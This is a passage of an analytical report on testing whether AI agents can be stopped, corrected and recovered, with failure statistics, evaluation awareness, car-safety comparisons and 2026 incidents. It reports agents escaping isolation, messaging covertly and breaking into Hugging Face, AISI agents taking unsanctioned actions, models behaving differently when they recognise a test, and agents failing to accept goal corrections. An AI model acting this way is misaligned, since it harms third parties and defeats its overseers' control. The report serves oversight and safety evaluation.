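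The effects of early training seem to hold up reasonably well against unrelated data and badly against a few direct contradictions. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (July 2026) applied harmless, unrelated training to two aligned versions of Qwen3-32B. The aligned behaviour eroded in both, but much less in the version with midtraining. This result comes from a single training run. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model whose original training included extra text about well-behaved AI was misaligned in 9% of tests, compared with 34% for a comparison model that had the same later training. A claim that a behaviour "survives fine-tuning" means little unless it specifies the kind and amount of fine-tuning data.

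### Agents that pass alone and fail together

Suppose an agent keeps a company's payments account at a target balance. When the account is €1,000 short, the agent moves in €1,000. If the company runs three copies of the agent that have no information about each other, each moves in €1,000, which leaves the account €2,000 over. Each then takes out €2,000, which leaves it €4,000 short. The error doubles every round, although no copy has broken its instructions.

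In symbols, with e as the error, α as the total strength of the correction and ℓ as the delay in steps:

e(t+1) = e(t) − α × e(t−ℓ)

Without delay, the error dies away only if α is between 0 and 2. One copy has an α of 1, but three together have an α of 3, which is too high. Delay lowers the upper limit to about 0.285 when the figures are five steps old, so even a single agent that corrects the whole error each time will overshoot by more and more.

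*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) tested language-model agents in a loop of this kind on eight numerical questions. Outside code calculated each correction, and the agents were prompted to follow it. They passed on the delayed signal, with some deviations. This does not show that agents follow this equation when they check each other's facts in ordinary work.

Menon and colleagues' handover experiment is better evidence, since Qwen3-235B kept its goal when working alone but lost it after reading a weaker agent's history. The payments agent's sub-agents could inherit mistakes in a similar way through their written instructions. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) warn more generally that groups of agents may collude or fail to coordinate in ways that nobody could predict from the members' individual properties.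 The company therefore has to test the group it intends to run, at its intended size, and test again when it adds copies.

### Stability against correction

A system that holds steady in a bad state is harder to correct, yet it can get a good score on some stability measures. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* gave persistently faulty evidence to agents without a recovery mechanism. It found that their behaviour settled down because they had adapted to this evidence, while their answers moved away from the task. A measure of change alone would have rated them well. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) added artificial inertia to agents' emotional tone and found that too much inertia risked making them persist too long and adapt late.

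To test correction directly, Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions, and observed them for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal. A tester who scored them on consistency would have marked this as a success. Menon and colleagues caution that agents that resist drift may also lack corrigibility.

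One possible reply is that only a system's acceptance of correction needs to stay stable, and everything else may change when an authorised person asks. GPT-5.1's behaviour gives some support for this. It kept its goal under pressure from messages and dropped it when the system prompt changed, so a model can both resist pressure and accept correction.

The reply is right about the aim, but the agent still has to recognise a valid correction. That is easy when the system prompt is rewritten, but an email telling the payments agent to use new bank details could come from the finance director or from a fraudster. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user when their message contradicted the system prompt, and whether that is drift or obedience depends on who the user is. Accepting correction is also a trained behaviour like any other, so a few contrary examples might weaken it while the model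 continues to endorse it in conversation, as happened with the shipping charter.

The company can test for this by repeating its stop tests and measuring the failure-to-yield rate in the first hour, after 1,000 payments and after every model update. For comparison, it would send the same orders from people without authority. If the agent obeys 98 of 100 valid orders at the start and 80 of 100 after 1,000 payments, the company should record that as instability, even if the share of wrong payments has stayed at 1%.

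## How much a set of test results can prove

Suppose the payments agent obeys 100 stop orders out of 100. An agent that ignores 3% of stop orders would also obey all 100 about one time in 20, so this result does not rule out a 3% failure rate. Ruling out lower rates takes more runs. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, resemble real use, and are scored correctly. Language models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

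### Counting rare failures

If an agent obeys each order with probability p, and the runs don't affect each other, it obeys all n orders with probability pⁿ. The 95% lower bound on its success rate is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any lower, a clean record would be less than 5% likely.

| Runs without a failure | Success rate they support |
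|---|---|
| 20 | 86% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, n runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many runs.

Whether 99% compliance is enough depends on how often staff order the agent to stop. If they do so 50 times a year, an agent that obeys 99% of stop orders has a 39% chance of ignoring at least one that year. At 99.9% compliance, the chance is 5%.

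Testers have to fix the number of runs in advance. If they keep going until they get 299 clean runs in a row, even a poor agent will pass eventually. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 runs to support a 99% success rate. If the testers repair the agent after a failure, they have a new system and must start counting again. The test can also reject a good agent, because one with a true success rate of 99.9% has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs.

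Now suppose that 10 of 122 runs fail, a case whose background comes in the next section. The observed failure rate f is 8.2%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates:

( f + z²/2n ± z √( f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is about 4.5% to 14.4%, or from one failure in 22 runs to one in 7. The simpler textbook interval, f ± z√(f(1 − f)/n), is unreliable when failures are rare. If the tests produce no failures, its width is zero, which would wrongly imply certainty that the agent never fails.

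### Shared causes, different tasks and mistaken judges

Runs that share a cause of failure give less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose the company gets 300 clean runs by testing 15 invoice layouts 20 times each. If the layout alone decides whether the agent obeys, the other 19 runs of each layout add nothing, and the company really has 15 results. More generally, the number of independent runs that the test is worth is roughly

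n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per layout and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same layout.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent runs | Success rate supported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 90% |
| 1 | 15 | 82% |

The company can't work out ρ from these results, because every run ended the same way. It would do better to use 300 different layouts and spread the runs over several days, in case the network or the bank's test server behaves differently from day to day.

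Two safeguards can also fail for the same reason. The agent's built-in checks and a second model that reviews its payments might each miss one wrong payment in 100. If their errors were independent, both would miss only one wrong payment in 10,000, but the errors may not be independent. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) states that software errors are usually systematic rather than random, and that separate teams writing the same program tend to make the same mistakes. Two copies of one model are likely to share even more mistakes than two such teams.

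A success rate also depends on the mix of tasks tested. The overall ControlBench failure rate of 0.63 that Li and colleagues reported describes an agent that meets all six task categories equally often. For an agent that mainly gathers internal information, the failure rate of 0.93 for that category is a better guide. Or suppose the payments agent ignores 1% of stop orders in general but 20% of those that arrive just after it has handed work to sub-agents. If 5% of test orders arrive at such moments, the test will show a failure rate of about 2%. At the end of the month, when half the orders might arrive at such moments, the rate would be 10.5%. Testers who report results for each situation separately can recalculate the rate for a new mix, unless the mix includes a situation they didn't test.

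Many tests rely on another model to judge the runs. If f is the true failure rate, s the share of failures the judge catches and a the share of good runs it wrongly flags, then

flagged share = s × f + a × (1 − f)

If a judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs flagged the 10 runs out of 122, the best estimate of f is 4.3%, about half the raw figure. Missed failures matter more when the record is clean. If the judge misses a random fifth of failures, 299 clean runs still rule out rates above about 1.25%. But if it misses every failure of one kind, such as payments that a sub-agent makes after the stop, a clean record of any length gives no evidence about how often that kind occurs.

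People who know the right answers should therefore check a sample of the judge's verdicts, including some for runs it passed. Agreement between two automated judges is weaker evidence, since they may make the same mistakes.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model could detect a test from an implausible company name, an unusually tidy inbox or a dilemma that looks designed.

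In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, then asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether its purpose was to get a task done or to measure performance. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

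These figures depend on the method. Questions that worked well for one model worked poorly for another, which lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Records written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model that judged them. The test also uses direct questions, so it measures what models can recognise when prompted, but not how often they think about tests unprompted or whether they would act on the thought.

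Counting how often a model mentions being tested can give very different results from asking it afterwards. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who searched only the models' written reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

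More recent models vary in how often they show signs of recognizing a test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. In its report on Claude Mythos 5 the same month, Anthropic called the rates of awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found signs that models suspected a test in 19% of hazardous tasks with a single exchange and 6% of those in which the model acted step by step. Most of these signs came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained none, and the GPT models showed their reasoning too rarely for a firm conclusion.

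Models may act differently when they recognise a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the *SayDo* runs in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused that difference, because the more obviously dangerous tasks could have prompted both suspicion and caution. In one run, a model guessed that the evaluators wanted it to complete a hazardous pour and went ahead.

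Experiments that alter a model's internal activity come closer to showing a cause. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that suppressing the model's internal signs that it is aware of being tested modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had little effect on other tests. Anthropic suggests a harmless explanation, which is that the model may spot misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, and would then do the same in real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work finding that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and further work finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

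Let q₁ be the agent's failure rate when it believes it is in a test and q₀ its rate when it does not. Let r(test) and r(use) be the shares of runs in which it holds that belief during tests and in real use. Then

failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = (r(test) − r(use)) × (q₀ − q₁)

This formula does not include the number of runs. Suppose the payments agent ignores 5% of stop orders when it classifies the work as real and none when it classifies it as a test. It classifies 90% of test runs and 20% of real runs as tests. Its failure rate is therefore 0.5% in tests and 4% in use. With 50 failures in 10,000 test runs, the Wilson interval is about 0.4% to 0.7%. More test runs would narrow the interval around 0.5%, but the failure rate in use would still be 4%.

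The gap between an agent's behaviour in tests and in real use can close in two ways. The agent may behave the same whatever it believes, even if it is good at spotting tests, or it may suspect a test equally often in both settings. The second case is plausible, since models in one of Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues' experiments mistook records of real work for tests about half the time.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a newly developed model mentions a test in safety evaluations with how often it does so in real traffic. The rates were similar except in tests of whether the model could be tricked into breaking its rules. This comparison is a sensible check on whether the tests look contrived, but it counts only what the model writes, which can be misleading, as the Opus results show.

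The payments company can test stop orders better by sending some during ordinary work. A stop drill delays work by a few minutes, and if it arrives at a random moment through the usual channel, the agent has little to distinguish it from a real order. The company cannot do the same with faults that would lose real money.

### Drivers on a test track

Carmakers have faced a similar measurement problem for years: can an ordinary driver keep control when part of the car fails? Their standard for electrical and electronic faults, ISO 26262, puts controllability into four classes, in which a higher number means less control:

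| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general; the fault is at most a distraction |
| C1 | More than 99% of average drivers can usually avoid harm |
| C2 | More than 85% can usually avoid harm |
| C3 | The average driver usually cannot, or can barely, avoid harm |

As Schildbach explains, engineers add this number to scores for how often the driving situation occurs (up to 4) and how badly people could be hurt (up to 3). A total of 10 means the strictest safety requirements, level D, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 mean levels C, B and A. A potentially fatal fault in an everyday situation is therefore level D if drivers can't control it and level B if nearly all of them can. Highly automated cars generally get the controllability rating C3, because the person inside may be unable to drive.

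An industry code of practice accepts a controllability rating of C2 if at least 20 drivers face the fault and all of them keep control. *Objective Controllability Assessment for Unintended ADAS Reactions* (Weitzel, 2013) derives this number from the formula used for the clean stop tests. Twenty successes support a claim that at least 86% of drivers would keep control, just above the required 85%. Supporting C1 would take 299 drivers, which the code describes as too much effort, so carmakers commonly rely on expert judgement to separate C1 from C2.

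VDA's *Standardization-Project Safety requirements for Steer-by-Wire-Steering Systems* (2022), a study for the German car industry, applied the 20-driver rule to cars with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Experts had rated 12 combinations of car and fault as C0. Ordinary drivers then experienced the faults on a test track at up to 80 km/h, and one driver leaving the lane was enough to reject the rating. Nine combinations passed, and two failed because one driver left the lane in each. The twelfth had only 15 valid results, all successes, which is enough to support a claim that at least 82% of drivers can control the fault.

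The passed tests don't establish the experts' claim of the most controllable class, because 20 successes are far too few to support even C1. The failed tests are also ambiguous. In one, 23 of 24 drivers stayed in the lane, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 80% to 99%.

The drivers also knew someone was watching, which made them more attentive than usual. The researchers varied the time and place of the fault, gave the drivers a cover story about the purpose of the study, and included laps without a fault, followed by the same questions. They limited each driver to two faults because drivers who have met several begin to expect another. They concede that these measures reduced the problem but did not remove it.

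All of this would suit a drill for the staff who have to stop the payments agent. A clerk who knows a drill is due on Tuesday morning will react faster than one who doesn't. The sample sizes also carry over, as does the use of an observable result rather than people's own ratings. Drivers rated 10 of 279 faults as dangerous even when they had kept control.

The comparison with car testing fails in three ways. An agent might respond strategically to being tested, whereas a steering wheel that locks for a tenth of a second on the test track will also do so on the road. Twenty runs of one model share the same weights and may share the same weakness, unlike tests with 20 different drivers. An update can also change the agent overnight, while next year's drivers will be much like this year's.

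### One score or three minimums

A single score for safety would make systems easy to compare. Here are three invented payments agents, with controllability as the share of stop orders that work in time, recovery as the share of lost money that staff get back, and stability as the share of disturbed runs that return within bounds:

| Agent | Controllability | Recovery | Stability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
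| A | 96% | 83% | 91% | 90% |
| B | 75% | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 76% | 92% |

Agent B ignores a quarter of its stop orders, and nearly a quarter of agent C's disturbed runs never return within bounds, yet both have a higher average score than agent A. The cube root of the product of each agent's three scores penalises low values more than the average does, but it ranks the agents in the same order, with 89.8% for A, 90.2% for B and 91.3% for C.

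Suppose the company instead requires at least 95% for controllability, 80% for recovery and 90% for stability. Only agent A passes, and a high score on one property can no longer make up for a low score on another.

The case for averaging is that strengths sometimes make up for weaknesses. The agent that keeps the supplier address book needs little controllability, because staff can restore the whole book in the morning. Separate minimums can reflect this if the company sets them for each use. The addition in ISO 26262 is compatible with separate minimums, because the sum decides how strict the safety requirements are and cannot excuse a car from meeting them.

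Even for a single property, an average can hide important differences between agents. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) suggest plotting an agent's success against task difficulty. Two agents might each obey 90% of stop orders, with one ignoring them only when dozens of sub-agents are running and the other ignoring them at random. But the company can use the first safely by limiting the number of sub-agents.

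A minimum should apply to the lower end of the interval rather than to the observed rate. If agent A's 96% comes from 100 runs, the interval starts at 90%, so the company has not shown that the agent meets the 95% minimum. Showing this at the same observed rate would take nearly 2,000 runs. Having three minimums also increases the chance of a wrong pass. To keep the total risk of a misleading bound at 5%, the company can allow each minimum a third of that risk, which raises the number of runs without a failure needed to support a lower bound of 99% from 299 to 408.

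### Writing the assumptions into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It connects a claim to the test results and lists what else must be true for the results to support it. The payments company might claim that its agent ignores fewer than 1% of valid stop orders, and offer 299 clean runs as evidence. The argument then needs these assumptions:

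| Assumption | Support for it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The runs are independent | Different invoices, stages and days | Failures that cluster around one layout |
| The tests resemble use | A comparison with last quarter's work | A new tool or kind of supplier |
| The scoring catches failures | Bank records and hand-checked samples | A late payment that the scoring missed |
| The agent behaves no worse in use | Unannounced drills during real work | More failures in drills than in tests |
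| The system has not changed | A log of versions and permissions | Any update |

The last column lists when staff should withdraw the claim. Schildbach raises the same difficulty for automated cars, where a purely statistical test strictly requires that nobody change the system during the test. A company that updates its agent every month would have to repeat the 299 runs each time, or argue from other evidence that the update could not affect stopping.

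The fourth assumption is usually the hardest to support. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results, so that readers can judge how far to rely on them. Sometimes the right answer is to make no claim: according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. (Some questions lie beyond any amount of testing, as proofs discussed later make clear.)

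The company can also change the argument so that it depends less on the agent's behavior. If the company claims only that staff can halt payments by revoking the bank credential, it matters much less whether the agent obeys stop orders. The argument then depends on someone being awake to revoke the credential, the bank rejecting it within a minute of being revoked, and no sub-agent holding another one.

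## What real incidents show about stopping and recovery

A drill shows what happens when someone presses the stop button, while real incidents also show how often nobody presses it. Perez, whose theory treats stopping as an institutional practice, studied about 1,400 reported cases of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of those he kept in his analysis. He did not record how long the stops took, so stopping times have to come from accounts of individual events. Four events from the summer of 2026 provide some of these times.

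### Who stops harmful systems

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms that a non-profit maintains. An event belongs in it only if it would not have happened without an AI system. The May 2026 copy held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400. Each model read the same summaries and news reports without seeing the other's answers. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

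| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A private organisation's own decision | 76 | 6.3% |
| A regulator or other public agency | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |

In 2016, for example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after it began producing racist messages. In 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. Built-in cut-offs, what most people mean by a kill switch, account for only 32 of the 241 stops.

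The distinction between a stop and no stop is less clear than the table suggests. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. A security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall in 2016, and the incident is coded as having no stop, although the mall took its robots off patrol within days. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended its tests, and that is coded as a stop. In both cases the operator withdrew its machines after the harm was over, so the coding depends partly on whether the coder treats the harm as one collision or as the continued use of the fleet.

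### Whether anybody could have stopped them

The models also judged whether a stop had been feasible in each incident. A stop could be a switch or a legal power. The models chose from four answers: somebody had a stop and used it, somebody had one and didn't use it, nobody had one although it was possible, or no stop was feasible even in principle.

No incident fell into the last group, but Perez counted a stop as "possible" even if it required technology that nobody had built yet. For example, in 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from a bright sky. Perez counts a stop as possible there because engineers could have developed better hazard detection.

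In 972 of the incidents, nobody stopped the system. A stop was available but unused in 340 of them, and none was available in the other 632. For those 632, Perez recorded what was missing. He classed the gap as technical if somebody would have had to build something, as with the Tesla. He classed it as legal or institutional if a means of stopping the system existed but nobody had the authority to use it or to make the operator use it. His example of a legal or institutional gap is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Critics documented its errors and defendants challenged it, but no institution had the job of suspending it.

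| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Legal or institutional gap | Technical gap | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

(The first four rows and the last three divide the same 632 incidents in two ways.)

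The time available probably explains much of this pattern. A scoring program does its damage over months, and its operator can switch it off at any time, so the gap is the lack of anyone who can make the operator do so. When a car is about to hit a lorry, there is no time for a court to intervene. Only a mechanism that detects the danger and acts by itself would help, and if nobody has built one, the gap is technical.

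Perez's figures for agentic systems are limited evidence about software agents, because his definition also includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involve vehicles, 8 involve robots, 1 involves another kind of system and only 6 involve software agents. Six cases are a small basis for conclusions about an agent that pays invoices. Perez registered his main hypotheses in advance, but he made this breakdown after the fact.

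Agentic systems more often kept running because nobody used an available stop than because they lacked one. Perez found 120 incidents with such systems, of which 38 ended in a stop and 82 did not. Of those 82, 35 lacked a stop and 47 had one that nobody used. The figure of 47 may be too high, because the two models often disagreed about whether a stop was available or merely possible, and Perez called it available by default. Still, a company that buys a better stop button without deciding who will press it may leave the larger problem unsolved.

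People stopped agentic systems in 32% of incidents and non-agentic systems in 18%. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. He found only two cases of a system resisting a stop. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers in 2025 despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither case is good evidence that the system had a motive to keep running. The robotaxi, for example, could have been moving to a safer place to stop.

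### Unreported stops and mistaken coders

A database of harms misses most of the stops that worked. Suppose that agents go wrong 1,000 times. Staff stop 900 of these faults early, and the database records 18 of them. It also records 72 of the 100 faults that nobody stops. Nobody stopped the fault in 80% of the 90 recorded incidents, even though staff stopped 90% of all faults. Perez points out that the database also accepts near harms, which reduces the bias, but it does not label them, so the size of the reduction is unknown. The database also over-represents recent and visible events such as deepfakes. Perez's 80% figure therefore describes reported harms and does not estimate how often attempts to stop an AI system fail.

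The use of two models to code the incidents is a smaller worry for that figure. They gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of incidents. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.46. That is mediocre, although kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category. Perez settled disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance, which worked against his thesis. Settling them the other way would raise the share of incidents without a stop to 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share was 83%.

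Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the two models had agreed, and changed 5.

The division into legal and technical gaps is much less reliable. The models agreed on feasibility in only 60% of incidents (kappa 0.32), and there is no agreement figure for the legal or technical label. Perez also told the models to code a large group of harms, those from AI-generated content spread through platforms, as legal gaps. He did so because the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. But he accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content beforehand, which is a technical gap if one cares more about prevention.

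Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal gaps. If all 249 were counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez's own check reverses only 78 cases that a related tie-breaking rule had settled, and gives a legal share of 68%. So the claim that stopping AI is mostly a legal problem depends heavily on how one classifies deepfakes. The finding about physical harms and agents depends on it much less, because few of those cases involve such content.

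### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The times below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. The time of the last recorded action comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

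| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to a test whose agents are misusing a shared internal service; they let it run |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have administrator control of the service, and take it offline |
| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt version goes online; the tests resume the next day |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first confidential data from Hugging Face |
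| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action in the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI agent system broke in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives an alert about a separate set of agents |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |

On 27 June the detection worked, and staff correctly traced the alert to the agents, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run. In terms of the timing condition, the failure was in the decision, so a drill that began with the order to stop would not have revealed it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It is now working on a system that automatically ends a test if the staff it alerts don't respond within a short time.

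The repair of 6 July is an example of incomplete recovery. Staff replaced the compromised service and blocked the routes that the agents had used. Less than 47 hours later, agents had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and by that afternoon they had set up a new message board. OpenAI notes that the model behind them had been in training while the earlier message board existed, but does not claim that the model learned to set up message boards then. If it did, rebuilding the server would not have removed the habit, because that does not change a model's weights. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in storage.

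Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday the 13th. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last recorded action came after the security team had cut network access. The intrusion ended about 58 hours after it first reached confidential data, over a weekend. Several monitoring tools had raised alerts during the attack, but nobody had connected them or raised their priority. The company says that a serious alert will now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

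By 16 July Hugging Face had rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, and had begun replacing others as a precaution. To decide what to repair, its staff had to work out what the agents had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran an openly available model on their own servers and finished the analysis in hours. A recovery plan that relies on a model should therefore include testing that model on realistic logs. The agents had also copied private source code and five datasets, some of which apparently included test solutions, and rebuilding the machines could not undo that.

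OpenAI says its monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had covered these tests. This is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own estimate about a known attack, and the June alert shows that an alert is not enough.

The outside review did not examine most of the response. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes both the June decision and the shutdown of 19 July, for which only OpenAI has given a detailed account.

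### A contained test, a late discovery and a withdrawal

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident two weeks later. On 28 July, its staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber test. AISI says it contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. The activity had begun on 25 July, according to AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

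This case shows how fast an operator can shut down its own test environment once it knows there is a problem, and an hour is a respectable time. It provides very little evidence about whether the agents would have obeyed an order to stop, because staff halted the evaluation and isolated the systems from outside. The agents had not broken an explicit rule either. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had deliberately given them internet access without telling them what they must not do with it.

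The Medicare case is mainly about detection. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. OpenAI learned of the access in August, between 44 and 74 days later, and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Incident plans should set a deadline for telling the people affected as well as one for stopping the agent, because the owner of a system may be able to limit damage that the agent's operator cannot see.

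The fourth event is the US government's order to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, which was not an attempt to stop a misbehaving agent. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and had given a small group of users Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. The order came on 12 June and cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models that day. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm.

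The withdrawal measures a provider's power to withdraw a model that runs on servers it controls. It would have worked just as well on a model that resisted every order. The restoration is more instructive. Anthropic trained a classifier, a separate filter, to block the demonstrated bypass. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. Perez notes that current laws on stopping AI include almost nothing about how a system may return to service. Here the return had stages and a checkable condition, though the condition covered only the one known bypass.

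### Where the time went

The table counts detection from the start of the event, stopping from detection, and restoration from the stop.

| Event | Detect | Stop | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents inside Hugging Face, from 11 July | Unknown | Unknown; about 58 hours including detection | Compromised machines within 3 days; all credentials unknown |
| OpenAI's agents on the internet, from 8 July | 11.5 days | 5.6 hours until staff began stopping the tests | Unknown |
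| AISI's test, from 25 July | About 3 days | About 1 hour | Unknown |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | 44 to 74 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ordered off on 12 June | Unknown | Same day | 19 days |

Where both times are known, detection took far longer than stopping. At OpenAI, detection took 98% of the total time, so halving the 5.6 hours spent on stopping would have made almost no difference to the outcome. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents went from running their first command to having administrator control of several clusters in under 13 hours. A team that noticed the first command immediately and took 5.6 hours to act could have prevented the later stages, but would have been too late to protect the confidential data that had already leaked.

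These numbers depend on the starting point. Measured from the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service on 26 June, detection took about a day and the decision to take the service offline took another eight. Both measurements are accurate, but they point to different repairs. The end point is just as uncertain, because OpenAI reported that all work with the model family behind the break-in was shut down by 23 July, then found one more version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

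Records from two parties can also conflict. In noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents had full control of an outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July, but OpenAI's first confirmed time for this is 11:34. The difference of about seven and a half hours matters little in an intrusion that lasted days, but it is longer than OpenAI's whole stopping time.

The times also don't show why the agents acted as they did. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, thought the attack was mainly meant to find out how the scoring program worked. METR, the evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, says outside researchers would have to rerun the models in similar situations and examine their training data to settle such questions (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent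 root cause investigations*).

These rates do not apply to ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, and its main model in the incident was a prototype it never meant to release. AISI had also disabled some safeguards, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that customers could not buy the models in those configurations. AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 also combines results from several models on two tasks that called for hacking. The rate among customers is probably far lower, but they run far more tasks. At one unsanctioned action per 100,000 tasks, ten million tasks a day would produce 100 such actions.

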